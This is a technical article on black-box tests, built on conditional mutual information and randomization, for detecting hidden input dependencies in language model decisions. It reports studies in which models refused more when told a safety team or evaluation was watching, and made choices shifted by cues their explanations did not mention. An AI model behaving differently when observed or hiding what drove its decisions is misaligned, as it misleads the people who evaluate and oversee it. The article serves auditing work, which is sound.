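# Black-box information-theoretic tests for hidden dependencies in model behavior

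## What a hidden dependency is and how information theory measures it

A hidden dependency is an influence of an input feature on an AI model's output that the task does not justify and the model does not disclose. Suppose a language model grading grant applications normally approves 50% of them. When the prompt adds a sentence saying that someone will review the decision, the model approves 60% of the same applications, but it never mentions the review in its written explanations. The extra approvals therefore come from the added sentence. Measuring the model's leniency with that sentence in the prompt would overstate its leniency in everyday use, where the sentence is absent.

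Real models behave in much this way. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, varying only a short note before the request. Compared with no note, a note saying that an AI safety team reviews the responses raised the refusal rate by 7.1 percentage points, and a note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised it by 13.8. Some of the 7.1-point increase probably reflects monitoring in general, since a note that mentioned only logging for service quality raised the rate by 2.5 points. The study recorded refusals but not explanations, so it shows that the notes influenced the models but not whether the models' answers ever acknowledged that influence.

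Whether a model discloses what influenced its decision needs a separate test, such as the one in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved otherwise identical loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when one sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unverbalized when the model cites it in at most 30% of such cases, so "hidden" is a matter of degree and depends on the chosen cut-off.

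The feature can also be a prior outcome, meaning the result of an earlier task or decision that should not affect the current one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes/no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five points on average.

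### The cue, the output and black-box access

C is the cue, the feature suspected of affecting the output. It equals 1 when the prompt contains the review sentence and 0 when it does not. Y is the output, here approve or reject. X is the rest of the input, including the application and the instructions.

A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield an approval on one run and a rejection on the next. One approval with the cue and one rejection without it therefore don't prove that the cue had an effect. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) address this problem by comparing whole distributions of outputs to measure how they depend on each token (word or word fragment) of the prompt. Likewise, the question in the grant example is whether, for a given application,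 the probabilities of approval and rejection change when the review sentence appears.

A tester can ask this with black-box access, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines as having only inputs, outputs and externally observable behavior. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that a black-box auditor can still choose the inputs, including situations that have not yet come up, and can query an AI system repeatedly, which is hard to do with a firm's human hiring managers. The method also works the same way whatever is inside the model. However, the tester cannot see the model's internal activations, from which a probe (a small classifier) might read the same property directly.

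Output probabilities are a borderline case between black-box and grey-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies them as grey-box information, a limited view of the system's inner workings. The distinction makes little practical difference to a tester whose interface returns them along with the text, so "black-box test" below includes tests that use these probabilities.

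### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Shannon introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to calculate how much of a message gets through a noisy channel. The same calculation works with the cue as the message and the model's answer as the noisy signal received.

Entropy is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

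The sum runs over the possible outputs. The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, with natural logarithms. For a yes/no output that is "approve" with probability p, the formula becomes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 when the output is certain and has a maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty on learning the cue:

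I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

Here H(Y|C) is the entropy of the output that remains when the cue is known, averaged over the values of the cue. Conditional mutual information does the same subtraction for someone who already knows the rest of the input:

I(C;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|C,X) = Σ p(x) I(C;Y|X = x)

This quantity is how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the output once the rest of the input is known. The right-hand form is more practical to use, since one can compute the mutual information separately for each prompt and then average over prompts.

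This quantity, I(C;Y|X), is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the output Y is independent of the cue C given the rest of the input X. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) defines it as the distance from the actual joint distribution P of the three variables to the nearest distribution Q in which C and Y are independent given X. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. So if each prompt occurs both with the cue and without it, I(C;Y|X) = 0 is equivalent to the hypothesis that the model's answers do not depend on the cue.

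Researchers already use this quantity to study a related question about language models. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning and final output, given the prompt, to determine when reading the reasoning can help a monitor.

In the grant example, suppose the tester includes the review sentence half the time. Suppose also, for now, that the 50% and 60% approval rates hold for each application when the model grades it many times. The approval rate across both conditions is then 55%.

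- Uncertainty without knowing the cue: H(0.55) = 0.9928 bits.
- Uncertainty knowing the cue: the mean of H(0.5) = 1 and H(0.6) = 0.9710, which is 0.9855 bits.
- Dependence: 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits.

### Why a ten-point shift is so few bits

A grant program that receives 10,000 applications would approve 1,000 more of them because of one sentence. Most people would call that a large effect, although 0.0073 bits looks negligible.

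Part of the reason is that the measure concerns single decisions, and nearly all the uncertainty in a single decision here comes from the model's own randomness, so the cue removes less than 1% of it. Someone who sees one decision and has to guess whether the review sentence was in the prompt does best by guessing "yes" after an approval and "no" after a rejection. They will be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

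The other part is that information grows with the square of the shift. For a cue that is present half the time and moves the approval rate by a small amount δ around an average of p,

I ≈ δ² / (8 p (1 − p) ln 2) bits.

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.55 this gives 0.0073 again. Halving the shift to five points, the size of Temkit's average effect, divides the information by four, to about 0.0018 bits near even odds. The information also increases as p(1 − p), in the denominator, gets smaller. A cue that takes approvals from 0% to 10% also shifts them by ten points, but it carries 0.052 bits, about seven times as much, because any approval then reveals that the cue was present. A figure in bits is therefore hard to judge alone, so it makes sense to give the shift in percentage points too.

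### What conditioning on the rest of the input adds

So far every application has responded to the cue in the same way. Suppose instead that the review sentence moves half of the applications from 75% approval to 25%, and the other half from 25% to 75%. This might happen if the prospect of review made the model stricter on unusual proposals and more generous to conventional ones. Overall approval is then 50% with or without the sentence, so a tester who pools all the decisions gets a mutual information of zero. But each application has an average approval rate of 50%, which becomes 25% or 75% once we know whether the sentence is present. The conditional mutual information is therefore H(0.5) − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.811, or about 0.19 bits, which is about 26 times the dependence in the original example.

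Effects that cancel like this occur in practice. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies the common practice of putting many items into one prompt to save money. The "cue" here is which 24 other items share the prompt, their order, and the item's own place among them. Across five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, sorting the same 2,000 items into new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers. Trivial edits such as renaming the item labels also changed some decisions, but 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer. One correct student answer got full marks when graded alone, partial marks in two random batches, and full marks again in another. Yet AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model's ratings separate positive items from negative ones, differed from one-at-a-time grading only by between −0.033 and +0.010,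 because upward and downward shifts mostly offset each other.

Xie and Alanwar also derive a square-root law that mirrors the square in the approximation above. If the model decides by comparing a latent score with a cut-off at the median, surroundings that account for 1% of the variance in scores flip 4.5% of the decisions. An effect that looks negligible as a share of variance can therefore be large as a share of decisions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern for the language model that judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. Changing the judge's instructions can leave the totals close together while changing many individual verdicts, most often into or out of a tie.

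The tests auditors use, which are mostly simpler than an estimate in bits, can also miss effects that cancel out. Garg and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues both rely on McNemar's test, which takes the prompts whose answer changed with the cue and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. This works well when a cue has a consistent effect, but in the example where half the applications go up and half go down, the changes balance and the test would not detect the dependency.

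Pooling can also show a dependence where there is none. Suppose the review sentence has no effect on the model's decisions, and the model approves 80% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones. If the sentence happens to accompany 80% of the strong applications and only 20% of the weak ones, approval is 68% with the sentence and 32% without it. The pooled mutual information is about 0.096 bits, thirteen times the figure for the original example, and all of it comes from the quality of the applications. Conditioning on the application reduces it to zero. If the tester assigns the sentence at random, this error disappears, and the pooled mutual information becomes a lower bound on the conditional one, though possibly a very loose one.

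How loose the bound is depends on how random the model's answers are. Suppose the approval rates are again 50% and 60%, but the model is deterministic, so each application always gets the same decision under the same prompt. If the review sentence changes a tenth of all applications from rejected to approved and has no effect on the rest, the pooled mutual information is still 0.0073 bits. The conditional mutual information is 0.1 bits, because the cue fully determines the answer for a tenth of the applications. Garg and colleagues' experiment was close to this case, because each model picked its most probable next token at every step. Their 7.1-point rise means that the note about the safety team changed the response to at least 7.1% of the harmful requests. If the note is present half the time, the conditional mutual information is at least 0.071 bits, roughly twenty times the 0.0036 bits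 that the same shift would give if every request were close to a coin flip.

### What the measure covers and what it leaves out

For a yes/no decision with a consistent effect, a difference in percentages is enough and is easier to read. An information measure is useful because it is more general. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (2013) notes that mutual information captures the strength of a dependence whatever its functional form, and that it applies to any two variables, including numbers, vectors and categories, even when they are of different types. Suppose the grading model gives marks from 1 to 5. Without the review sentence it gives every application a 3, and with the sentence it gives 1 or 5 with equal probability. The average mark is 3 either way, and the correlation between the sentence's presence and the mark is zero, but the mutual information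 is one bit because any mark reveals whether the sentence was present.

The output can also be a paragraph of text, but the result then depends on which features of the text the tester keeps. Processing an output can remove information about the cue but cannot add any (the data processing inequality). If a tester reduces each written assessment to "approve" or "reject" and finds no dependence on the cue, the tone or the reasons in the text may still depend on it.

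Mutual information doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a cue that lowers approvals from 50% to 40% scores the same 0.0073 bits as one that raises them to 60%. The direction often matters to an auditor. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes short cues that push a model first toward one option and then toward the other. On triage dilemmas, these cues shifted choices by 15.0 points on average. Even where the models had shown no detectable preference beforehand, the two opposite pushes had significantly unequal effects in 44.4% of conditions.

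Mutual information is also symmetric, I(C;Y) = I(Y;C), so it can't show by itself which variable influences the other. The tester has to establish the direction through the design of the test, for example by setting the cue before the model answers. For sequences of decisions, a related measure called transfer entropy takes the order of events into account by conditioning on the output's own past.

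The number also doesn't reflect what an output means. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. In free text, a trivial change in wording can therefore produce a large number. If the review sentence made the model open every assessment with "Hello" where it would otherwise write "Hi", the result would be a full bit, over a hundred times the figure for 1,000 extra approvals in 10,000.

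Whether an influence is wrong is also a separate judgment. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave a later audit to determine whether the shift is inappropriate for the task. In the grant example, if the program's rules gave applicants the benefit of the doubt in reviewed cases, approving 60% of those cases could be correct grading, and the dependence would still measure 0.0073 bits.

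## Designing the test: what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to record

To test whether the review sentence influences the grant-grading model, a tester has to decide exactly what to use as the cue C, how to record the output Y, what to include in X, and whether to assign the cue or use it as it occurs in existing logs. The first three choices determine what a positive result means, and the fourth determines whether a trustworthy test is possible.

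### Choosing the cue

Adding a sentence that announces a review also makes the prompt longer, and the sentence may sound more formal than the text around it. If approvals rise from 50% to 60%, any of these changes could be responsible. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call an edit like this a compound treatment. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence per question. The model's answers clearly depend on the text of the question, but the experiment gives no reason to call this a dependence on gender.

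To control for the effect of adding any sentence, the test can use a placebo, a sentence that resembles the cue in length, position and tone but lacks the content under test. If the cue is "A member of the audit team will review this decision", the placebo could be "A member of the records team will file this decision". Suppose the model approves 50% of applications with no added sentence, 54% with the placebo and 60% with the cue. Then only six of the ten percentage points come from the mention of a review. A closer placebo isolates a narrower feature. Filing also suggests that someone keeps a record, so this comparison measures the effect of review beyond that of record-keeping. If the placebo were about office opening hours, the comparison would include both effects.

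The placebo should also change about as much text as the cue does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of clinical cases, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14% of its answers. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical triage, comparing each edit with a rewording of matched size, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Running the same prompt several times is not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the model's run-to-run variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of rewording.

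These null results are weaker than they look, because the triage data contain only 100 cases and a reworded case may differ slightly in meaning, so the real edit has to change more answers to stand out from rewording. The method does detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's.

Changing a single label in a fixed sentence matches the test conditions even more closely than using a placebo. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes a monitoring notice that named an automated auditing system instead of a human evaluator, with the rest of the monitoring language unchanged. The models' vocabulary became more varied over the conversation in both cases, but the increase was 2.7 percentage points smaller with the automated observer than under strict human observation. This difference is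 modest given the standard deviation of 9.3 points, but the length or tone of the notice is unlikely to explain it.

To test whether a prior outcome affects behavior, the tester likewise keeps the record of the earlier attempt and changes only its result. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Adding a failed software call and its error message to the transcript raised the probability that a model would choose the same call again, out of four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also paired the call with a neutral acknowledgement and with a message reporting success, and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. A tester who only compared transcripts containing the failed call with transcripts containing no earlier call would have mistaken what was mostly copying for a reaction to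 failure.

A tester can write ten versions of the cue and ten of the placebo and draw from them at random, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of a single pair. If the cue usually comes with some other feature, it helps to vary the two independently. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and American subjects in English, which made it impossible to separate the effects of culture and language. Running all four combinations would fix this. Likewise, if the grant program announces reviews only in its formal instructions, the tester should try formal and informal instructions, each with and without mention of a review.

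### Cues that are too artificial

A notice in capital letters saying that AI safety auditors are watching would look strange in a grant application. A model might respond to the strangeness, or take it as a sign of a test, and the result would then be weak evidence of how ordinary review notices affect it. The best way to avoid this is to copy the wording of real notices and put the cue where they normally appear, for example in the program's standing instructions. If the cue has to be odd, the placebo should be equally odd.

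The condition without the cue can be artificial too. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues, by analogy with human subjects, that telling a model it is unwatched gives it information and a reason for suspicion. "Nobody will review this decision" is therefore a flawed control for "someone will review this decision", even though the two sentences match closely. The paper's own design leaves observation out of the prompt altogether. A placebo sentence on an unrelated subject avoids the problem nearly as well and keeps the prompt length equal.

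A plausible cue can still change more than the tester intended, because a model fills in details that the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and randomly varied the price of 40 grocery products. When they had the model supply the missing details, the shopper's last purchase price and the price of a competing product both rose with the shelf price. The simulated demand curve first rose and then fell, whereas about 1,000 human respondents bought less as the price went up. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that human subjects may also fill in missing details this way. In the grant example, the model might infer from the review sentence that the sums are large or the rules strict. Any resulting change in its behavior would still be an effect of the sentence,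 but the tester would be wrong to describe it as a reaction to being checked.

Using complete, real prompts is better than adding the missing details for the test. If the program's actual instructions already give the size of the grants and the rules, the model has less to guess and the tester has added nothing unusual. Gui and Toubia found that details added to fill such gaps become artificially prominent in the model's decision. They recommend telling the model about the experimental design instead. That works for simulating shoppers but is unsuitable here, because announcing an experiment would itself be a cue that the model is being evaluated.

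### Recording the output

It is safest to save everything the interface returns: the full text, the final decision and any output probabilities. The tester can't recover unsaved detail later.

Probabilities matter because a cue can change them without changing the most likely answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "yes" that falls from 95% to 85%. If the tester records only the top answer, the measured dependence is zero. If the tester records the probabilities and the cue is present half the time, it is 0.021 bits, almost three times that of the original grant example. They also found a real case when they asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but the answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after rewording.

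Yang and colleagues also report a "mutual information", but theirs measures how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. A high value therefore means that the edit had little effect, whereas a high I(C;Y|X) means that the output depends strongly on the cue. Their finding that their measure has low power doesn't show that I(C;Y|X) has low power.

For the many commercial models that don't return probabilities, the tester has to run each prompt repeatedly and count the answers, as Gui and Toubia did with 50 draws per prompt. They also fixed the exact model version. Otherwise, if all the runs with the cue take place in one week and all the runs without it in the next, a model update in between will look like an effect of the cue. Randomizing the order of the runs prevents this, and the tester should also log the version, sampling temperature and time of each run.

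Refusals and unreadable answers need their own category. Suppose the model normally approves 50 of 100 applications and rejects 50, and the review sentence makes it withhold judgment on ten from each group. If the tester discards the 20 incomplete cases, 40 approvals and 40 rejections remain, and the approval rate is still 50%. If "no decision" is counted as a third output, the pooled mutual information is 0.11 bits. Discarding these answers conditions on something that the cue has changed. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the same mistake in economic studies of how education affects wages that include only people with jobs, although education also affects who has a job.

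### Choosing what to condition on

X should contain everything that could affect the output and is settled before the cue appears, such as the application, the instructions, the order of earlier material and the model's settings. It should exclude anything the cue could change. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents this as a rule of thumb for experiments in general, with a medical example. If a treatment saves weak patients, the treated survivors are a weaker group than the untreated survivors, so comparing only survivors understates the treatment's benefit.

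With language models, the most tempting mistake is to condition on the model's written reasoning. Suppose the review sentence makes the model write more favorable reasoning, and the decision then follows from that reasoning. The cue influences the decision, but conditioning on the reasoning, R, blocks the path under study. Once R is known, the cue gives no further information about the decision, so I(C;Y|X,R) is zero even though I(C;Y|X) is positive.

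This worry is realistic because reasoning can carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning never mentioned the hint. But a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, showed that this reasoning still carried some of the hint's influence. How much passes through the reasoning varies, however. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that models often kept their original answers when the intermediate steps they had produced, such as the rubric items behind a grade, were edited. So anywhere from none to nearly all of the total dependence could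 remain after conditioning on the reasoning.

Conditioning on a summary of the reasoning can also make the decision appear to depend on an input that has no influence on it. Suppose the model approves a borderline application on half of its runs, with or without the review sentence. It writes a cautious explanation whenever the prompt mentions a review, and also whenever it is about to reject. Among the cautious explanations, the approval rate is 50% with the sentence and 0% without it, because without the sentence the model writes a cautious explanation only before a rejection. I(C;Y|X,R) is therefore 0.19 bits, even though the sentence does not affect the decision.

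A tester makes the same error by analyzing only the runs in which the model mentions the review. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes a parallel case in which researchers evaluate a community policing program only in the places that carried it out properly. The remedy is to compare all runs with the cue against all runs without it, and to treat the reasoning as a second output. To find out how much of the influence goes through the reasoning, the tester can run a separate experiment that holds the reasoning text fixed and changes only the cue.

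Sometimes a tester needs the model's own rating of an application, for instance because the cue might matter more for applications that the model considers borderline. The cue may influence the rating if the tester asks for it afterward, but asking first may prime the later decision. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this trade-off for surveys of people, where the researcher has to accept one risk or the other. With a language model that has no memory between conversations, the tester can avoid both risks by getting the rating in one conversation and the decision in another.

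### Why logs of unique prompts are so hard to test

Suppose the tester doesn't run the model but receives 1,000 logged decisions. Some of the prompts contained the review sentence and some didn't. Each decision is about a different application, so the tester can't directly compare decisions on the same application with and without the sentence.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this obstacle is fundamental. Their theorem concerns a continuous conditioning variable X, one that can take any value in a range, so that the same value practically never occurs twice. Let α be the highest false-alarm rate that the tester will accept, usually 5%. For any number of observations:

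If P(alarm) ≤ α for every distribution in which C and Y are independent given X, then P(alarm) ≤ α also holds for every distribution in which they are dependent given X.

A test's power is its probability of detecting a dependence that exists. The theorem means that a test that keeps false alarms at 5% in all circumstances has at most 5% power against any dependence, however strong. Such a test is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time without looking at the data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

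To see why, suppose the model approved every application with the review sentence and rejected every one without it. The sentence may cause approval, or some intricate feature of the applications may determine both which ones the program selects for review and which ones the model approves. If every application occurs only once, some rule of the second kind will fit any set of records perfectly, and under that rule the sentence adds no information about the decision beyond what the application provides. A test that must never report a dependence when such a rule holds, however contrived the rule, therefore can't report one here.

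Prompts are strings of text, so strictly speaking they are not continuous. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, showed that this offers little comfort, because the difficulty depends on how rarely values repeat. Let n be the number of records, and ρ the probability that J fresh draws of X would all be different, for any J of at least n(n − 1). Then

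power ≤ αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 logged applications and allows a 5% false-alarm rate, and there is a 99% chance that even 100 million applications would contain no duplicate. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real dependency, is then at most about 7%. That lack of duplicates is plausible for long grant applications. Logs of short customer questions contain many repeats, so a tester can compare answers to identical prompts, though the result will apply only to the prompts that recur.

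To get further with unique prompts, the tester has to assume that some of the contrived explanations are false. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual assumptions: a specific formula for how the variables relate, a smooth relationship, or knowledge of how the cue depends on everything else. Smoothness means that similar applications have similar chances of review and approval, so the tester can group them and compare within groups. Kim and colleagues show that broad groups mix unlike applications and produce false alarms, while narrow ones contain too few cases to detect much. Hore and colleagues add another assumption, that the cue becomes more likely as some other quantity increases. This would suit a program that reviews harder cases more often, provided that a difficulty score captures everything relevant about an application.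 For text, both similarity and difficulty are hard to define convincingly.

### Assigning the cue by coin flip

Shah and Peters note that the problem does become testable when the distribution of the cue given the rest of the input is known. A tester who flips a coin for each application, and adds the review sentence on heads, knows this distribution exactly, because the chance of the sentence is 50% whatever the rest of the application says.

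Candès, Fan and colleagues turned this knowledge into a general procedure, the conditional randomization test, in *Panning for Gold* (2016). The test works as follows for the grant model.

1. Flip a coin for each application, run the model on the resulting prompts and record the outputs.
2. Compute a statistic T that grows with the dependence between cue and output, such as the difference in approval rates or an estimate of I(C;Y|X).
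3. Keep the applications and outputs as they are, flip the coins again to get a new list of cue labels, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this K times to get T₁, …, T_K.
4. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + the number of T₁, …, T_K that are at least as large as T) / (K + 1).

If the cue has no influence, the outputs don't depend on the original coin flips. The original labels are then one more random list, and T should not stand out from the other values. If 12 of 999 repetitions give a value at least as large as T, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The repetitions take little compute because they use new labels but no new queries to the model.

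This test needs no theory of how the model reaches its answers, which is what a black-box tester knows least about. Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy explain in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) that the false-alarm guarantee holds for any statistic, and that a badly chosen one only reduces power. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) applies the test to surveys in which people choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes, such as immigrants with different occupations and countries of origin. An audit that puts several random cues in each prompt has the same structure.

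The coin doesn't have to be fair, or the same for every application. Suppose the tester deliberately adds the sentence to 80% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones, the imbalance that produced a spurious 0.096 bits in the earlier example. The tester draws each new list of labels using the same percentages, so it has the same imbalance. The spurious dependence therefore appears in T₁, …, T_K as well as in T, and doesn't trigger an alarm.

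With logs, the tester might estimate each application's chance of review and use the estimates in place of the coin. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) proposes a variant of the test that shuffles the existing labels, and proves that small errors in the assumed distribution raise the false-alarm rate only slightly. But the errors must be small for the dataset as a whole. The bound that Grünwald and colleagues cite adds to α the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all the labels, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the true chance of review is 52% and the tester assumes 50%, this distance is tiny for one record but about 0.47 for 1,000 records, so the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 52%. The actual rate may be far lower with a sensible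 statistic, but the bound no longer guarantees a rate near 5%. This problem doesn't arise when a program picks applications for review by lottery, because the chance of review is known.

### What randomization does for the interpretation

Deciding by coin flip whether to add the sentence also lets the test show causation. Nothing about the application can affect the coin, so if the outputs differ between heads and tails by more than chance, the added sentence caused the difference. In logs, two variables can be dependent without either influencing the other, because they share a common cause. That cause could be the quality of the applications, as in the earlier example, or their difficulty, if the program reviews hard cases more often and the model also rejects them more often.

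In principle, conditioning on the full input should deal with this better for a language model than for a human grader. The model's answer depends only on its input, its version and settings, and chance, whereas a human grader may have heard about a case from a colleague. But logs often omit some of this information. If the program introduced reviews in the same month that it switched to a newer model, and the logs don't record the model version, any effect of the switch will look like an effect of the review sentence.

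How the cue arises also affects the size of the measured dependence. Rahimzamani and Kannan (2017), in *Potential Conditional Mutual Information*, note that conditional mutual information can be close to zero despite a strong influence, because the rest of the input nearly determines the cue. Suppose the review sentence accompanies 99% of hard applications and 1% of easy ones, and completely determines the model's decision. The application nearly determines whether the sentence is there, so I(C;Y|X) is at most 0.081 bits. If a fair coin decided whether to include the sentence, the same model would score 1 bit. Rahimzamani and Kannan calculate the measure under an input distribution fixed in advance, which a fair coin provides for the cue. The result measures how strongly the model responds to the sentence. How much the sentence matters in everyday use also depends on how often it appears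 and in which prompts.

A tester who has both the logs and access to the model can replay logged prompts, combining realistic applications and instructions with random assignment of the cue. The tester removes any existing review sentence, flips a coin to decide whether to add the cue or the placebo, and submits each prompt to the same version of the model. Running each application several times under both conditions provides the repeats that the original logs lacked, so the tester can estimate the dependence for each application separately.

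## Estimating dependence when the output is a choice or its probabilities are visible

The formula for I(C;Y|X) contains true probabilities, which a tester who can only run the model doesn't know. What the tester has is a table of counts. The plug-in estimator puts the observed frequencies into the formula in place of the true probabilities. For a single application it is

Î = Σ [n(c,y) / n] × log₂ [n(c,y) × n / (n(c) × n(y))]

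Here n is the number of responses, n(c,y) is the number with cue value c and output y, and n(c) and n(y) are the row and column totals. The sum runs over the nonempty cells.

Suppose the grant model grades one application ten times, five times with the review sentence and five times without it.

| | Approve | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Without the sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 |
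| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each cell with a 3 contributes 0.3 × log₂(30/25) = 0.0789 bits, and each cell with a 2 contributes 0.2 × log₂(20/25) = −0.0644 bits. The four cells add up to 0.029 bits.

For many applications, the tester repeats this for each one and averages the results, weighting each application by its number of responses. Each application is a stratum, a group of observations with the same value of X. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses the same stratified estimate to train fairer classifiers, penalizing any dependence of the prediction on a sensitive attribute among cases with the same true outcome.

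### Why the estimate is too high

The estimate of 0.029 bits in this table is four times the true dependence in the running example, but it could arise even if the review sentence had no effect. If the model approves this application half the time regardless of the sentence, about 20% of such experiments will give three approvals in one condition and two in the other. Only about 25% will give equal numbers and an estimate of zero. The rest will give a positive estimate, and since the estimate can never be negative, averaging over many applications doesn't cancel the errors. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) describes the same problem in recordings of neurons, where chance differences between responses make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are.

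Entropy is a sum of terms −p ln p. This function curves downward, so estimates of p that scatter around the true value give too low an entropy on average. The curvature has size 1/p and the variance of the estimated frequency is p(1 − p)/n, so the shortfall in each term is half their product, (1 − p)/(2n). Summing over k categories gives a total downward bias of (k − 1)/(2n) nats.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines these shortfalls using the identity I(C;Y) = H(C) + H(Y) − H(C,Y). With r cue values and s outputs, the pair (C,Y) has rs categories, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and it enters with a minus sign:

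bias ≈ [(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / 2n = (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats.

Now suppose there are K strata and N responses in total. A stratum with n responses has weight n/N in the average, so the n cancels and every stratum adds (r − 1)(s − 1)/2N, whatever its size. The total is

bias ≈ K (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2N nats.

The same bias follows from G², a standard statistic for tables of counts. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that G² is proportional to conditional mutual information. It equals 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats. When there is no dependence, G² averages close to its degrees of freedom, K(r − 1)(s − 1), so dividing by 2N gives the bias.

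For 1,000 applications with 10 responses each, the bias is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 nats, or 0.072 bits, which is ten times the true dependence of 0.0073 bits. Only more responses per application reduce the bias, because adding applications increases K and N in proportion. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the true dependence takes about 1,000 responses per application.

Rules of thumb from other fields can mislead here. In a simulation that Ince and colleagues describe, the bias became negligible once there were 32 trials per stimulus for every possible response. For a yes/no decision, that means 64 responses with the sentence and 64 without for each application. The bias would then be 0.0056 bits, still three-quarters of the dependence the tester wants to measure.

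The formula is rough when strata are this small, because it assumes that every cell contains many responses. Suppose a model approves half the time regardless of the cue, and each condition has five responses. An exact calculation over all possible tables gives an average estimate of 0.091 bits, about a quarter more than the formula gives. But if the model always approves an application, every table is the same and the bias is zero, so the formula can greatly overstate the bias for a nearly deterministic model.

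The bias also grows with the number of output categories. If the model gives marks from 1 to 5 instead of a yes/no decision, s − 1 rises from 1 to 4 and the formula gives four times the bias. A tester who compares the two might conclude that the sentence affects the marks more than the decisions, when the difference is due to the bias. Ince and colleagues warn of the same mistake when comparing the exact timing of a neuron's spikes with a count of them.

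### Correcting the bias

The simplest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts the bias given by the formula, counting only the categories that occur. *Internal Planning in Language Models* uses the closely related Panzeri–Treves correction.

That 2025 paper reports the plug-in estimate in most of its experiments. The correction works well when every cell has plenty of responses. In the grant audit, the correction removes 0.072 of the 0.091 bits, leaving an apparent dependence of 0.019 bits when the sentence has no effect. That is still more than twice the true value in the running example.

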